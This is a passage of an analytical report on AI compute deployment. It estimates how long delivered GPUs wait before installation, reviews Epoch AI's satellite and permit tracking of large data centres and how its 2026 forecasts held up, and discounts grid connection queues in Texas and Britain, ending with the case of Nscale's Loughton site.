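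龙 finds it suspicious that the August and September deliveries add up to $8 billion, because the Financial Times reported on 2 October that Amazon was trying to sell the same value of Nvidia chips to outside investors and lease them back. The match is probably a coincidence, and even if it isn't, it hardly suggests that the chips spent long in a warehouse. The newspaper's sources said that the chips in the proposed sale were already in place at more than ten data centres across five states, so if they were the August and September racks, Amazon had installed them within about two months.

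None of the accounts gives the time a typical rack spends in storage. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein told Business Insider that power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware progress at different rates, so some waiting is normal. Jassy's claim to have sold most of 2027's capacity suggests customers are waiting for these racks, although DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* adds that the claim doesn't cover EC2, Amazon's standard service for renting servers.

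### Zitron's $200 billion estimate

In September 2026, Zitron also estimated that more than $200 billion of GPUs were sitting in warehouses across the whole industry. He started from $374 billion of construction in progress in company accounts.

Construction in progress is the accounting line for assets not yet in service. It includes a data centre's unfinished building, its transformers and cooling equipment, and the contractors' work so far. It can also include servers that are in a warehouse or that engineers are connecting or testing. Once an asset is ready for use, the company moves its cost to another line and begins to depreciate it, spreading the cost over the years of service. Stored chips therefore don't yet reduce reported profits, and 龙 argues that this makes the stockpile practically invisible in the accounts.

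The line doesn't separate chips from concrete, so an estimate of stored GPUs needs two more numbers:

GPUs in storage = construction in progress × share that is GPUs × share of those GPUs in warehouses

For $200 billion of the $374 billion line to be GPUs in warehouses, GPUs must make up at least 53% of the line, and more if any of them are elsewhere. If GPUs made up 30% of the line and half of them were already in data centres awaiting final tests, the same accounts would imply $56 billion of GPUs in warehouses.

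The estimate depends entirely on the 53% figure. It is higher than one might expect because companies now spend far more on equipment than on buildings, although money spent on a building stays in construction in progress much longer than money spent on a server. If a building takes two years and the spending is even, the average dollar stays there for a year. If equipment gets three quarters of capital spending, roughly Microsoft's recent split, then for every $100 of annual spending, construction in progress would hold $25 for buildings and $6.25 for each month that equipment waits. Equipment would make up 43% of the total with a three-month wait and 60% with a six-month wait.

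So a wait of only about four and a half months would bring equipment to 53%. GPUs alone would need a longer wait, because equipment includes ordinary servers and networking. Zitron's share is possible, but a wait of a few months could produce it, and some of that wait would be installation time inside data centres.

### How long $200 billion of chips would have to wait

If deliveries are steady, the stock in storage depends only on how fast chips arrive and how long they stay:

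stock waiting = monthly deliveries × months of waiting

The average value of racks in storage equals the value arriving each month multiplied by the average wait in months, a relationship known as Little's law. If Amazon receives $3 billion of racks a month and each waits two months, it always has $6 billion of them in storage. If each waits six months, it has $18 billion.

Dividing the stock by monthly deliveries gives the wait. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was about $35.9 billion a month, so Zitron's estimate implies

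$200 billion ÷ $35.9 billion a month ≈ 5.6 months

However, sales have been growing fast, so the chips now in storage would have arrived when monthly deliveries were smaller. It therefore takes more months of deliveries to reach $200 billion. With sales growing 110% a year, the wait is 6.8 months.

The wait also depends on who owns the chips. Nvidia's Hyperscale category brought in about $20 billion a month, so if those customers own the whole $200 billion, the wait is 10 months, or about 13 after allowing for growth. Buyers pay more for a complete server than Nvidia receives for its parts, so measuring deliveries in buyers' prices makes the monthly total larger and the wait shorter.

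Zitron writes that hyperscalers and neoclouds "take years to install" Nvidia's GPUs. If every chip waited two years, all the chips Nvidia sold in the past two years would still be in storage. At the same growth rate, they would be worth about $450 billion, more than the entire $374 billion of construction in progress. The hyperscalers' chips alone would be worth nearly $300 billion, about four fifths of construction in progress, which would leave little for the buildings.

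His total and his timescale are therefore hard to reconcile if the timescale describes the average chip. They fit together better if waits vary widely. For example, if three quarters of chips wait two months and the rest wait 22 months, the average wait is seven months, and a reporter could find plenty of examples of both short and long waits.

### How growth keeps chips offline

Growth keeps some chips offline even when a company installs every one on schedule, as in the earlier example of deliveries that double every year. More generally, if the computing power delivered to date grows g-fold a year and the lag is L months,

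running share = g^(−L/12)

The table gives the result at Epoch AI's long-run trend of 3.3-fold a year and at the more recent 2.6-fold.

| Deployment lag | Running, at 3.3-fold growth | Running, at 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 92% |
| 3 months | 74% | 79% |
| 6 months | 55% | 62% |
| 12 months | 30% | 38% |
| 24 months | 9% | 15% |

With a steady lag of six months, 38% to 45% of a company's computing power would be offline even if it bought no chips speculatively. The share of its chips offline would be somewhat lower, because newer chips are more powerful and so the number of chips grows more slowly than computing power.

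Fast growth makes it less strange that so many of Microsoft's Blackwells were not installed. If a company's total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a seven-month lag between delivery and installation leaves half of it offline. Total deliveries of a new chip grow much faster than that in its first year or two, so an even shorter lag could leave half of the Blackwells offline. The documents showed that fewer than half were installed, but the exact share isn't public, so the lag could also be somewhat longer.

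A constant lag between delivery and use can't explain running compute growing more slowly than total deliveries, but a lengthening lag can. For example, if total deliveries grow 2.6-fold in a year while the lag increases from three months to nine, the share of delivered compute that is running falls from 79% to 49%, and running compute grows only 1.6-fold.

In the extreme case, the lag grows by a month every month and no new chips come into use. That would fit the claim that Microsoft's chip count hardly changed in a year. Microsoft had reportedly expected to have 1.8 million accelerators installed by the end of 2024. If it met that target, it added only 22% over the next year and a half. But the Guardian's report doesn't establish that Microsoft met the target, and a second internal count from a known date would be much better evidence.

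### Weeks, months or years

Epoch AI allows "weeks or months" for installation. This excludes the time chips first spend with server assemblers, and Epoch AI gives no measurements for either period.

The time it takes to build a data centre is not the same as the time its chips spend in storage, though Zitron's argument that chips are stored for years relies heavily on data centres that were still unfinished long after they were announced. Amazon buys servers only a few months before it needs them, so if a building is six months late, the servers wait about six months, even if the whole project took two and a half years.

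Sources disagree about the extent of building delays. 龙 repeats a claim that about half of the US data centres due to start in 2026 faced delay or cancellation by April. SemiAnalysis says such figures come from forecasters who accept announcements without checking them.

Zitron's own data also include chips that can't have waited for years. Microsoft's installed fleet in mid-2026 included GB200s and GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and Nvidia started selling Blackwell in volume only around the beginning of 2025. Those chips therefore went from sale to installation in at most about a year and a half, and many must have taken less. But a count of installed chips is a biased sample, because it leaves out the ones with the longest waits.

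An average lag of three to nine months fits this evidence better than a few weeks or several years. Nine months is consistent with most of Zitron's $200 billion if neoclouds and other buyers own part of it, and three months fits normal delivery, assembly and testing. With 2.6-fold annual growth, a lag in that range would leave between 49% and 79% of delivered computing power running. Individual companies could fall well outside the range, especially if a large share of their chips was meant for one delayed site.

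Company accounts can roughly indicate whether the lag is getting longer. By Little's law, dividing the construction-in-progress balance by monthly capital spending on the same kinds of assets gives approximately how many months a dollar stays in that balance. A jump in this figure in a single quarter could come from a large delivery just before the accounts closed. A rise over several quarters would mean that buildings were taking longer, that chips were waiting longer, or that companies were spending more on buildings relative to servers. If equipment's share of spending was stable or rising and construction times hadn't changed, the most likely cause would be that chips were waiting longer.

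## Tracking data centre construction from satellite images and permits

Unlike company accounts, a satellite image can show whether a particular data centre has a roof, cooling equipment and a power supply. Chips can't run without these, so the equipment around a building limits how many chips can run inside. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has used images and permits to maintain a public database of large AI data centres. Forecasters can use it to check companies' claims, and it now goes back far enough to check Epoch AI's own forecasts.

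### How Epoch AI finds and reads a site

Analysts usually learn of a site from announcements, news reports or social media, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, but sometimes they have to search for it. For example, they knew that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, but not exactly where, so they looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

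From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, but cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation help distinguish it. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

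Permits can provide details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it can be much lower.

The date a building starts operating is harder to determine. By default, Epoch AI assumes it is 150 days after builders finish the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. A company's statement or a drone video can replace this estimate.

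### One site, from chillers to H100-equivalents

Colossus 2, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of the method because its owner later disclosed what was inside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 air-cooled chillers on 8 September 2025 and estimates that they could support 200 megawatts. The formula is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

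A statistical model of hundreds of cooling products estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which isn't part of IT power.

The remaining steps in the table treat the 200 megawatts as IT power. A GB200 is rated at 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the other computing equipment.

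| Step | Calculation | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 chillers × about 1.65 MW | 200 MW | A unit's true capacity can be half or double the model's figure |
| Chips | 200 MW ÷ 2.09 kW | 96,000 GB200s | Wrong chip type, or a building that isn't full |
| Computing power | 96,000 × 2.53 | 242,000 H100-equivalents | Little beyond the errors above |
| Cost | 0.2 GW × $38 billion per GW | $7.6 billion | One average cost for all sites |

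SpaceX, whose AI business now owns the site, gave better figures in its S-1, the document a US company files before listing its shares. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the AI servers alone. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts, and the chips are equivalent to 278,000 H100s. An estimate based only on the chillers would have been 16% too low for power and 13% too low for computing capacity. Epoch AI's published entry uses the figures from the filing.

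Other checks have also gone well. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same reference values, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the chillers at Colossus 2, that gives a range of 143 to 280 megawatts, which includes the correct value.

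Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI often has to guess the chip type too, inferring it from what the owner had bought one quarter earlier. If chips are typically installed more than a quarter after purchase, some buildings hold older models than the database lists. With the same overheads, 200 megawatts of H100s would provide 164,000 H100-equivalents, a third less than 200 megawatts of GB200s.

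### How much of the world's compute the database covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large US sites. They held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the roughly 15 million that vendors had delivered by late 2025. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

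Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. If the remaining compute needs as much power per H100-equivalent as the listed sites do, the world total is about 33 gigawatts of IT power, or 19 to 50 across the interval. Older chips need more power for the same work, so the total would be higher if the uncounted sites have many of them.

Epoch AI calculates the database's coverage from its estimates of chip sales. Most of the missing compute is probably at sites outside the database, especially those under 100 megawatts, which are hard to find. Some could also be in chips that nobody has installed yet.

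### The Federation of American Scientists' two case studies

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared images of two sites with public claims about them. The study does not contain the count of 37 new sites and 48 gigawatts that gentic.news attributes to the Federation. It is also not fully independent of Epoch AI, because the analyst had worked on Epoch AI's database.

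One site was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement supports this. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The opening date also moved from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

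The other was xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 megawatts. The analyst inferred that a second substation of similar size would also supply about 150 megawatts, and the utility's later statements matched this estimate. Photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. An image from October showed 12.

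The Federation concludes that satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding new sites or monitoring finished ones. The Ajman case supports the point about following construction, since free or archived images were enough to contradict a press release.

### Why trackers disagree about the same campus

Some estimates of a site's power differ because they measure different things. Each building at Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, has 103 megawatts of IT power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 147 megawatts of facility power. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from SynMax, which sells satellite and drone monitoring, gives 120 megawatts. These figures put the total for the eight buildings at 0.82, 1.18 and 0.96 gigawatts respectively. Announcements also mix these measures. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives 2 gigawatts of facility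 power for a Texas campus that its developer describes as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power.

Trackers also differ on how much capacity is already operating. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of Abilene's buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later, according to its *Changelog*, it cut this to two buildings and about 0.3 gigawatts because Oracle, which owns the chips, had posted that only 200 megawatts was operational.

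Capacity estimates also depend on where the boundary of a site is drawn. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the idea, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Counting everything on that land gives a much larger number than counting only OpenAI's buildings. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other. SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that can train a model together. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that two Google clusters top that ranking and that New Carlisle, Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic, is fourth.

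A large campus may also run a lot of ordinary cloud workloads. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio exceeded 1 gigawatt but used only about 500 megawatts for AI. Epoch AI corrected for this at Prometheus, where Meta houses some of its servers in weatherproof tents. In April 2026 it stopped counting five conventional data centres and a tent there after an industry expert said they weren't for AI. That cut its estimate of the site's planned total from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million.

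### Scoring the forecast of November 2025

When it launched the database, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would probably reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in 2026, and named the months. The results come from Epoch AI's pages *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (the Fayetteville site), *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and from the Colossus 2 entry. These pages give IT power, so the table shows IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's default ratios, which are 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2.

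| Site | Forecast | IT power and date | Facility power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW, 23 March 2026 | 1.09 GW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW, 15 June 2026 | 1.32 GW | 4 months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW, 14 June 2026, with no growth planned | 0.76 GW | No date |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 868 MW, projected for 14 July 2027 | 1.04 GW | 14 months, projected |
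| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW, estimated for 1 November 2026 | 1.15 GW | 4 months, estimated |

The three sites that have reached 1 gigawatt did so an average of 3.3 months late. Including the projection for Prometheus raises the average to 6 months. Neither average includes Fayetteville, because Epoch AI no longer expects it to reach 1 gigawatt. Even with the higher ratio, it would have only 0.89 gigawatts.

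The dates are imprecise because capacity in the database rises in steps. If each of the three sites had passed 1 gigawatt just after its last date below that level in the database, the average delay would be under two months. But Abilene's last two buildings may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimated their date by comparing them with an earlier building at a similar stage, and Oracle hadn't given a date.

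Epoch AI had expected all five sites to pass 1 gigawatt by the end of July, but only two did. The five sites had a combined capacity of about 4.2 gigawatts, compared with the forecast of at least 5, so the forecast was more accurate for total capacity than for individual sites.

The misses also have different causes. Abilene was late. Its builder, Crusoe, had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they still weren't online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI dates them to 23 May, so its date looks slightly early. Fayetteville was a borderline case from the start and turned out to be smaller than forecast. Part of the miss at Prometheus probably comes from the buildings Epoch AI removed. Forecasters should therefore allow for errors in a site's size as well as its schedule.

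The forecast would score much worse on IT power. New Carlisle is the only site with more than 1 gigawatt of IT power, and Epoch AI dates that to October, nine months after the date forecast for facility power.

Longer-range forecasts have slipped further. Epoch AI had expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now gives the second quarter of 2028.

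### How long the sites took to build

The same entries give build times, measured in the table from the first visible clearing of land. "First power" means the first sign that a building is operating.

| Site | Land clearing | First power | Months to first power | Months to 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 25 |
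| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 29 (estimated) |
| Fayetteville | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | None planned |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | September 2025 | 41 | 63 (projected) |

Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI was expanding next to an existing building. Meta cleared the land for Prometheus before the release of ChatGPT, so that site's 41 months are a poor guide to how fast Meta can build for AI when it is in a hurry. Sixteen months is a more reasonable guide for a new campus. After first power, the three sites that reached 1 gigawatt took another 8 to 13 months to do so.

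Measured construction time depends heavily on the starting point. Cleanview counts 12 months for Abilene's first buildings because it starts counting when the walls began to go up. Zitron dates the Fayetteville groundbreaking to July 2024, which would make the time to first power there 15 months instead of 30.

### Are the announced sites being finished?

In May 2026 Zitron argued on Where's Your Ed At that very few of the data centres that broke ground in 2023 or 2024 were complete. He had searched for a week and found only a handful. The six he was sure had opened ranged from 0.45 to 60 megawatts and took 10 to 32 months to build. He concluded that nobody had yet built a 1-gigawatt data centre, and that the industry was adding perhaps a few hundred megawatts of usable AI capacity each quarter.

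Zitron was right about some of the announcements. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as fully operational in October 2025, although only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. Epoch AI estimated that those seven had 398 megawatts of IT power, while the full plan was for 2.2 gigawatts. Zitron also correctly put Abilene at two buildings, weeks after Epoch AI had briefly counted four.

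Epoch AI and Cleanview both found from satellite images that New Carlisle had passed 1 gigawatt of total power in March. In May, however, no site had 1 gigawatt of IT power, and no campus of that size was complete.

Zitron's estimate of new capacity was too low. In early May the five sites in the forecast had about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, all of which had started up since June 2025. Part of that figure relies on Epoch AI's reading of images, which he doesn't trust. But New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had 1.1 gigawatts even if we count only buildings whose owners have given a chip count or a power figure. By November the five sites alone had reached 3.9 gigawatts, an increase of about 800 megawatts a quarter.

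The main problem is that Zitron looked for finished projects, but companies open these campuses one building at a time, and a campus that keeps expanding may never count as finished. New Carlisle has 18 working buildings and another 14 to come, yet it would count as unfinished, as would Colossus 2. His prediction that Abilene wouldn't be complete until mid-2027 also looks too pessimistic, since Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

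Zitron's point about Microsoft is harder to dismiss. Microsoft said it was adding about a gigawatt a quarter, but he could trace only about 342 megawatts, at the two Fairwater sites. He based part of that figure on the capacity of backup generators, which came to 225 megawatts for three buildings at Fayetteville. Epoch AI's cooling model gives 321 megawatts for only two of those buildings. The number of generators per building ranges from 13 to 47, which suggests that generator capacity is a poor guide to how much power the chips draw.

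Zitron doubts that so much capacity could exist without public records linking it to Microsoft, but such links can be hard to find. AJC's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) relied on public records to establish that Microsoft's building was inside a 615-acre campus belonging to another company, QTS. Epoch AI's database also misses roughly half of the world's AI compute. Most of Microsoft's gigawatts have not been located, but Zitron's search doesn't show that they don't exist.

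### What a camera can't see

Abilene's third building looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, but according to Zitron's sources it had barely any equipment inside in early April. Ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building, so they can't show whether equipment has been installed. Epoch AI sometimes looks at the cars parked at a site to judge whether it is under construction or operating, but cars don't show how many racks have arrived.

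Amazon's standard buildings are harder still, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI dated most of New Carlisle's later buildings using their roofs, their generators and the time earlier buildings took. Amazon's statement that about 500,000 chips were running there in October 2025 is stronger evidence, but it covers only the first seven buildings.

Infrared cameras can show whether equipment is switched on. Drone video of Prometheus from 31 August 2026 showed warm roof vents on four of six tents (67%), close to the 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity that was running. SynMax reported in about early December 2025 that its drones had found warm cooling equipment on both of Abilene's first two buildings. Epoch AI dates the second building's full operation to 24 December. Both could be correct, since a building gives off heat before it is fully operational.

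This heat shows that the chips are drawing power. SynMax calls it definitive evidence of live AI workloads, but a test run produces heat too. The thermal images also don't show whose work is running, and they cover only the hours of the flight. According to Cleanview, The Information reported that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of power and cooling problems.

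The database can also lag behind events or run ahead of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an increase at Abilene from 421 to 618 megawatts on 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle announced it. Four days later the figure rose again, to 824 megawatts, because the estimated date for the last two buildings had arrived, although the latest satellite image was from July.

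## Discounting announced projects for power, equipment and cancellation

Satellite images can confirm a data centre only after construction starts. To look further ahead, forecasters depend on companies' announcements and on connection queues, the lists of projects that have asked a grid operator for power and haven't yet received it. Both include far more capacity than companies are likely to build.

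The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. An extra 500 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 57 gigawatts, of which AI would take about 43. In Texas alone, data centre developers have requested about ten times that. Data centres don't draw their full requested power all year, but that can't explain such a large gap.

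### Queues larger than the grids

As of June 2026, large electricity users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for about 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, its chief executive told state senators (Vegas, *ERCOT Update*, 2026). ERCOT's record demand is 91.1 gigawatts (Nexithon Technologies, *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room*, 2026). In Great Britain, *Curate* (2026), a consultation paper by the energy regulator Ofgem, puts the queue of requests to connect at 125 gigawatts in June 2025, up from 41 gigawatts seven months earlier.

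| Grid | Data centre requests | Peak demand | Requests ÷ peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 73 GW | 45 GW | 1.6 |
| ERCOT | 427 GW | 91.1 GW | 4.7 |
| Oncor (part of ERCOT) | 293 GW | 33.3 GW | 8.8 |

The British figure is uncertain. Ofgem said in its press release that data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts, not 73.

The Texas large-load queue has grown much faster than anyone could build the projects in it. It grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It reached about 410 gigawatts after 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, which Billo (2026) presented to ERCOT's board.

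Most of these requests are at an early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown from April 2026:

| Stage | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

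Most of the requests were less than 18 months old, so the last row isn't a completion rate. It is fairer to compare the 9.1 gigawatts in the last two rows with the 63 gigawatts in the queue at the end of 2024. Even if all 9.1 gigawatts came from that group, only 14% of the group had reached those stages by April, though more may follow.

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) also defines "running" narrowly, as the highest load that projects have drawn, so a site approved for 500 megawatts that has never drawn more than 200 presumably counts as 200. This may be why Nexithon Technologies can report 10 gigawatts of "already energized" load for Oncor alone.

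### Why requests outnumber projects

A place in the grid connection queue costs little and can be worth a lot. Ofgem says that land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some firms specialise in securing all three and selling them together to a company that will build the data centre. Such a firm may need to sell only one or a few of its projects to make a good return, even if the others fail.

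Developers who intend to build also hold several places in the queues, in case one site runs into trouble. If a developer applies at five sites for a single 1-gigawatt campus, the queues grow by 5 gigawatts. At most 20% of that capacity will be built, even if the campus is certain to go ahead.

Part of the British growth came from developers who switched requests for at least 9 gigawatts from batteries to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025. The whole queue would also be implausibly expensive to build. Ofgem estimates that all 73 gigawatts would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. At recent exchange rates, that is nearly one and a half times what the four largest technology companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

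*Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, said speculation by developers had left queues "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT". Vistra sells electricity, so it has little reason to play down future demand.

Announcements of real projects can also mislead, because the headline figure often describes the final phase. ERCOT's total includes capacity that developers want as late as 2033. A forecaster needs the megawatts planned for each year and should count only those due within the forecast period.

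### The gates a project has to pass

A project becomes more credible as it completes certain stages, each of which produces a document. The table draws on the evidence ERCOT asks developers for and the milestones Ofgem has proposed.

| Gate | Document that proves it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Purchase contract or lease | An option to buy lets the developer walk away |
| Permit | Land use approval, air permit | Whether anyone will pay for the building |
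| Financing | Loan agreement or committed funds | Whether lenders can withdraw if the schedule slips |
| Tenant | Binding contract for computing capacity | How much of the site it covers |
| Firm grid agreement | Signed agreement giving megawatts and dates | Whether the grid upgrades finish on time |
| Equipment | Purchase orders for transformers and switchgear | The delivery date |
| Energised substation | The operator's approval to switch on, then metered load | How many chips are inside |

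Projects don't always pass the gates in this order, and some of the documents are weaker evidence than they sound. Under Ofgem's proposals, a developer planning to lease out a data centre would first show a non-binding agreement with a customer and later a binding one. But under Ofgem's preferred rule, the binding contract would only need to cover 20% of the computing capacity for one year, so a site could meet the requirement with the other 80% unlet.

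A signed grid contract doesn't guarantee when a project will get power. Data Center Frontier reports that the utility AEP Texas has contracts to add 41 gigawatts of load by 2030, nearly half of ERCOT's record demand. The utility's parent company says the timing depends on the resources available.

### How grid operators filter requests

ERCOT used to study large projects one at a time. In June 2026 the Texas regulator approved "Batch Zero", a joint study of projects of at least 75 megawatts that shows how much load the grid can support if they all connect. By late July, about 205 gigawatts of requests were eligible, according to Vegas. Another 274 gigawatts had no qualifying study, and 20 gigawatts dropped out because the developers hadn't supplied a computer model of the site's electrical behaviour.

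Even eligible projects may not get all the power they requested. ERCOT had provisionally put 65 gigawatts in a "base load" group, which the study takes as given, and hadn't yet decided on another 25. The remaining 114 gigawatts have to compete for capacity. Each of these projects may get all of its request, part of it, or nothing until a later batch, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The study will allocate power for each year from 2028 to 2032, so these projects have little chance of full grid power before 2028.

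Texas added an audit in August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered officials to verify the projects. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first 300 or so can't move forward until mid-December. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) says the audit report is due on 10 December.

According to early results reported by Nexithon Technologies, ERCOT reviewed answers from 257 developers and sent follow-up questions to about 80% of them. Common problems included missing proof that the developer controlled the site and equipment orders that it couldn't document. A forecaster shouldn't count site control or equipment orders as secured without that paperwork, though its absence doesn't prove that a project is speculative.

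Deposits discourage speculation more directly. ERCOT requires $50,000 of security per megawatt for Batch Zero projects. Ofgem proposes £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centres above 40 megawatts, which is 2.5% to 7.5% of the average construction cost and roughly 6 to 19 times ERCOT's requirement. Under Ofgem's proposal, the developer would get the money back when the site receives power and lose it if the project drops out.

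A simple calculation shows how such a deposit changes the queue. Suppose a developer gains V per megawatt if a project succeeds and loses the deposit F if it fails. Ignoring other costs, holding the place is worthwhile only if

chance of success > F ÷ (V + F)

If a completed project gains a hypothetical £1 million per megawatt, it needs at least a 19% chance of completion to justify the lower British fee and 42% to justify the higher one. Without a deposit, almost any chance is enough. The British queue may therefore shrink sharply if the fee takes effect, even if demand for AI stays the same. The remaining projects would also warrant a higher assumed completion rate than the old queue did.

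Historical completion rates are the other common way to discount a queue. ERCOT considered a "realization rate", based on how many computing projects had switched on as expected, but decided to rely on projects that qualify for Batch Zero. In late July, the Batch Zero rule would have kept 205 gigawatts, about 41% of the requested capacity. That is probably still far too high as a construction forecast, because it is more than twice the state's record demand.

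Power plants also wait in connection queues, and they have the longest record of how many queued projects get built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13% of the US generating capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies. Developers had withdrawn three quarters of the requested capacity. Power plants have different economics, so 13% is only a rough estimate of the completion rate for data centres that have little more than a connection request.

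### Loughton

Besides a connection request, the planned data centre in Loughton, just outside London, had a £2 billion construction pledge from Nscale, a British neocloud, and an agreement from Microsoft to be the main customer. The plan was for 50 megawatts of AI computing, with room to grow to 90, and 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. The site was due to start operating in early 2027.

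The chips would probably have needed more power than the first phase could supply. At 1.4 kilowatts each, and with Epoch AI's allowance for other computing equipment, they would use about 56 megawatts of IT power.

Nscale's Loughton site was due to receive electricity by the end of 2026. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) cites an October report in the Telegraph that this wouldn't happen until the 2030s. Windows Central's *Microsoft is no longer involved in a planned UK AI data center* gives the date as 2030. Both dates imply a delay of more than three years.

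Microsoft has withdrawn from Nscale's planned Essex data centre, and Nscale says it is looking for other sources of power. Windows Central cites a Guardian report that Microsoft left because of the grid problem. Reuters didn't identify a reason, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), and Microsoft said only that the decision concerned a single site. The grid delay is the most likely explanation, since the site's power problems had been public since July (Slashdot, *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*, 2026).

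In the spring, Loughton had a site, a funding pledge, a famous tenant and a date for its electricity supply. The tenant, whose commitment had made the project look safe, withdrew when the power was delayed. Projects can lose things they have already secured, so forecasters need to recheck earlier requirements when a later one slips.

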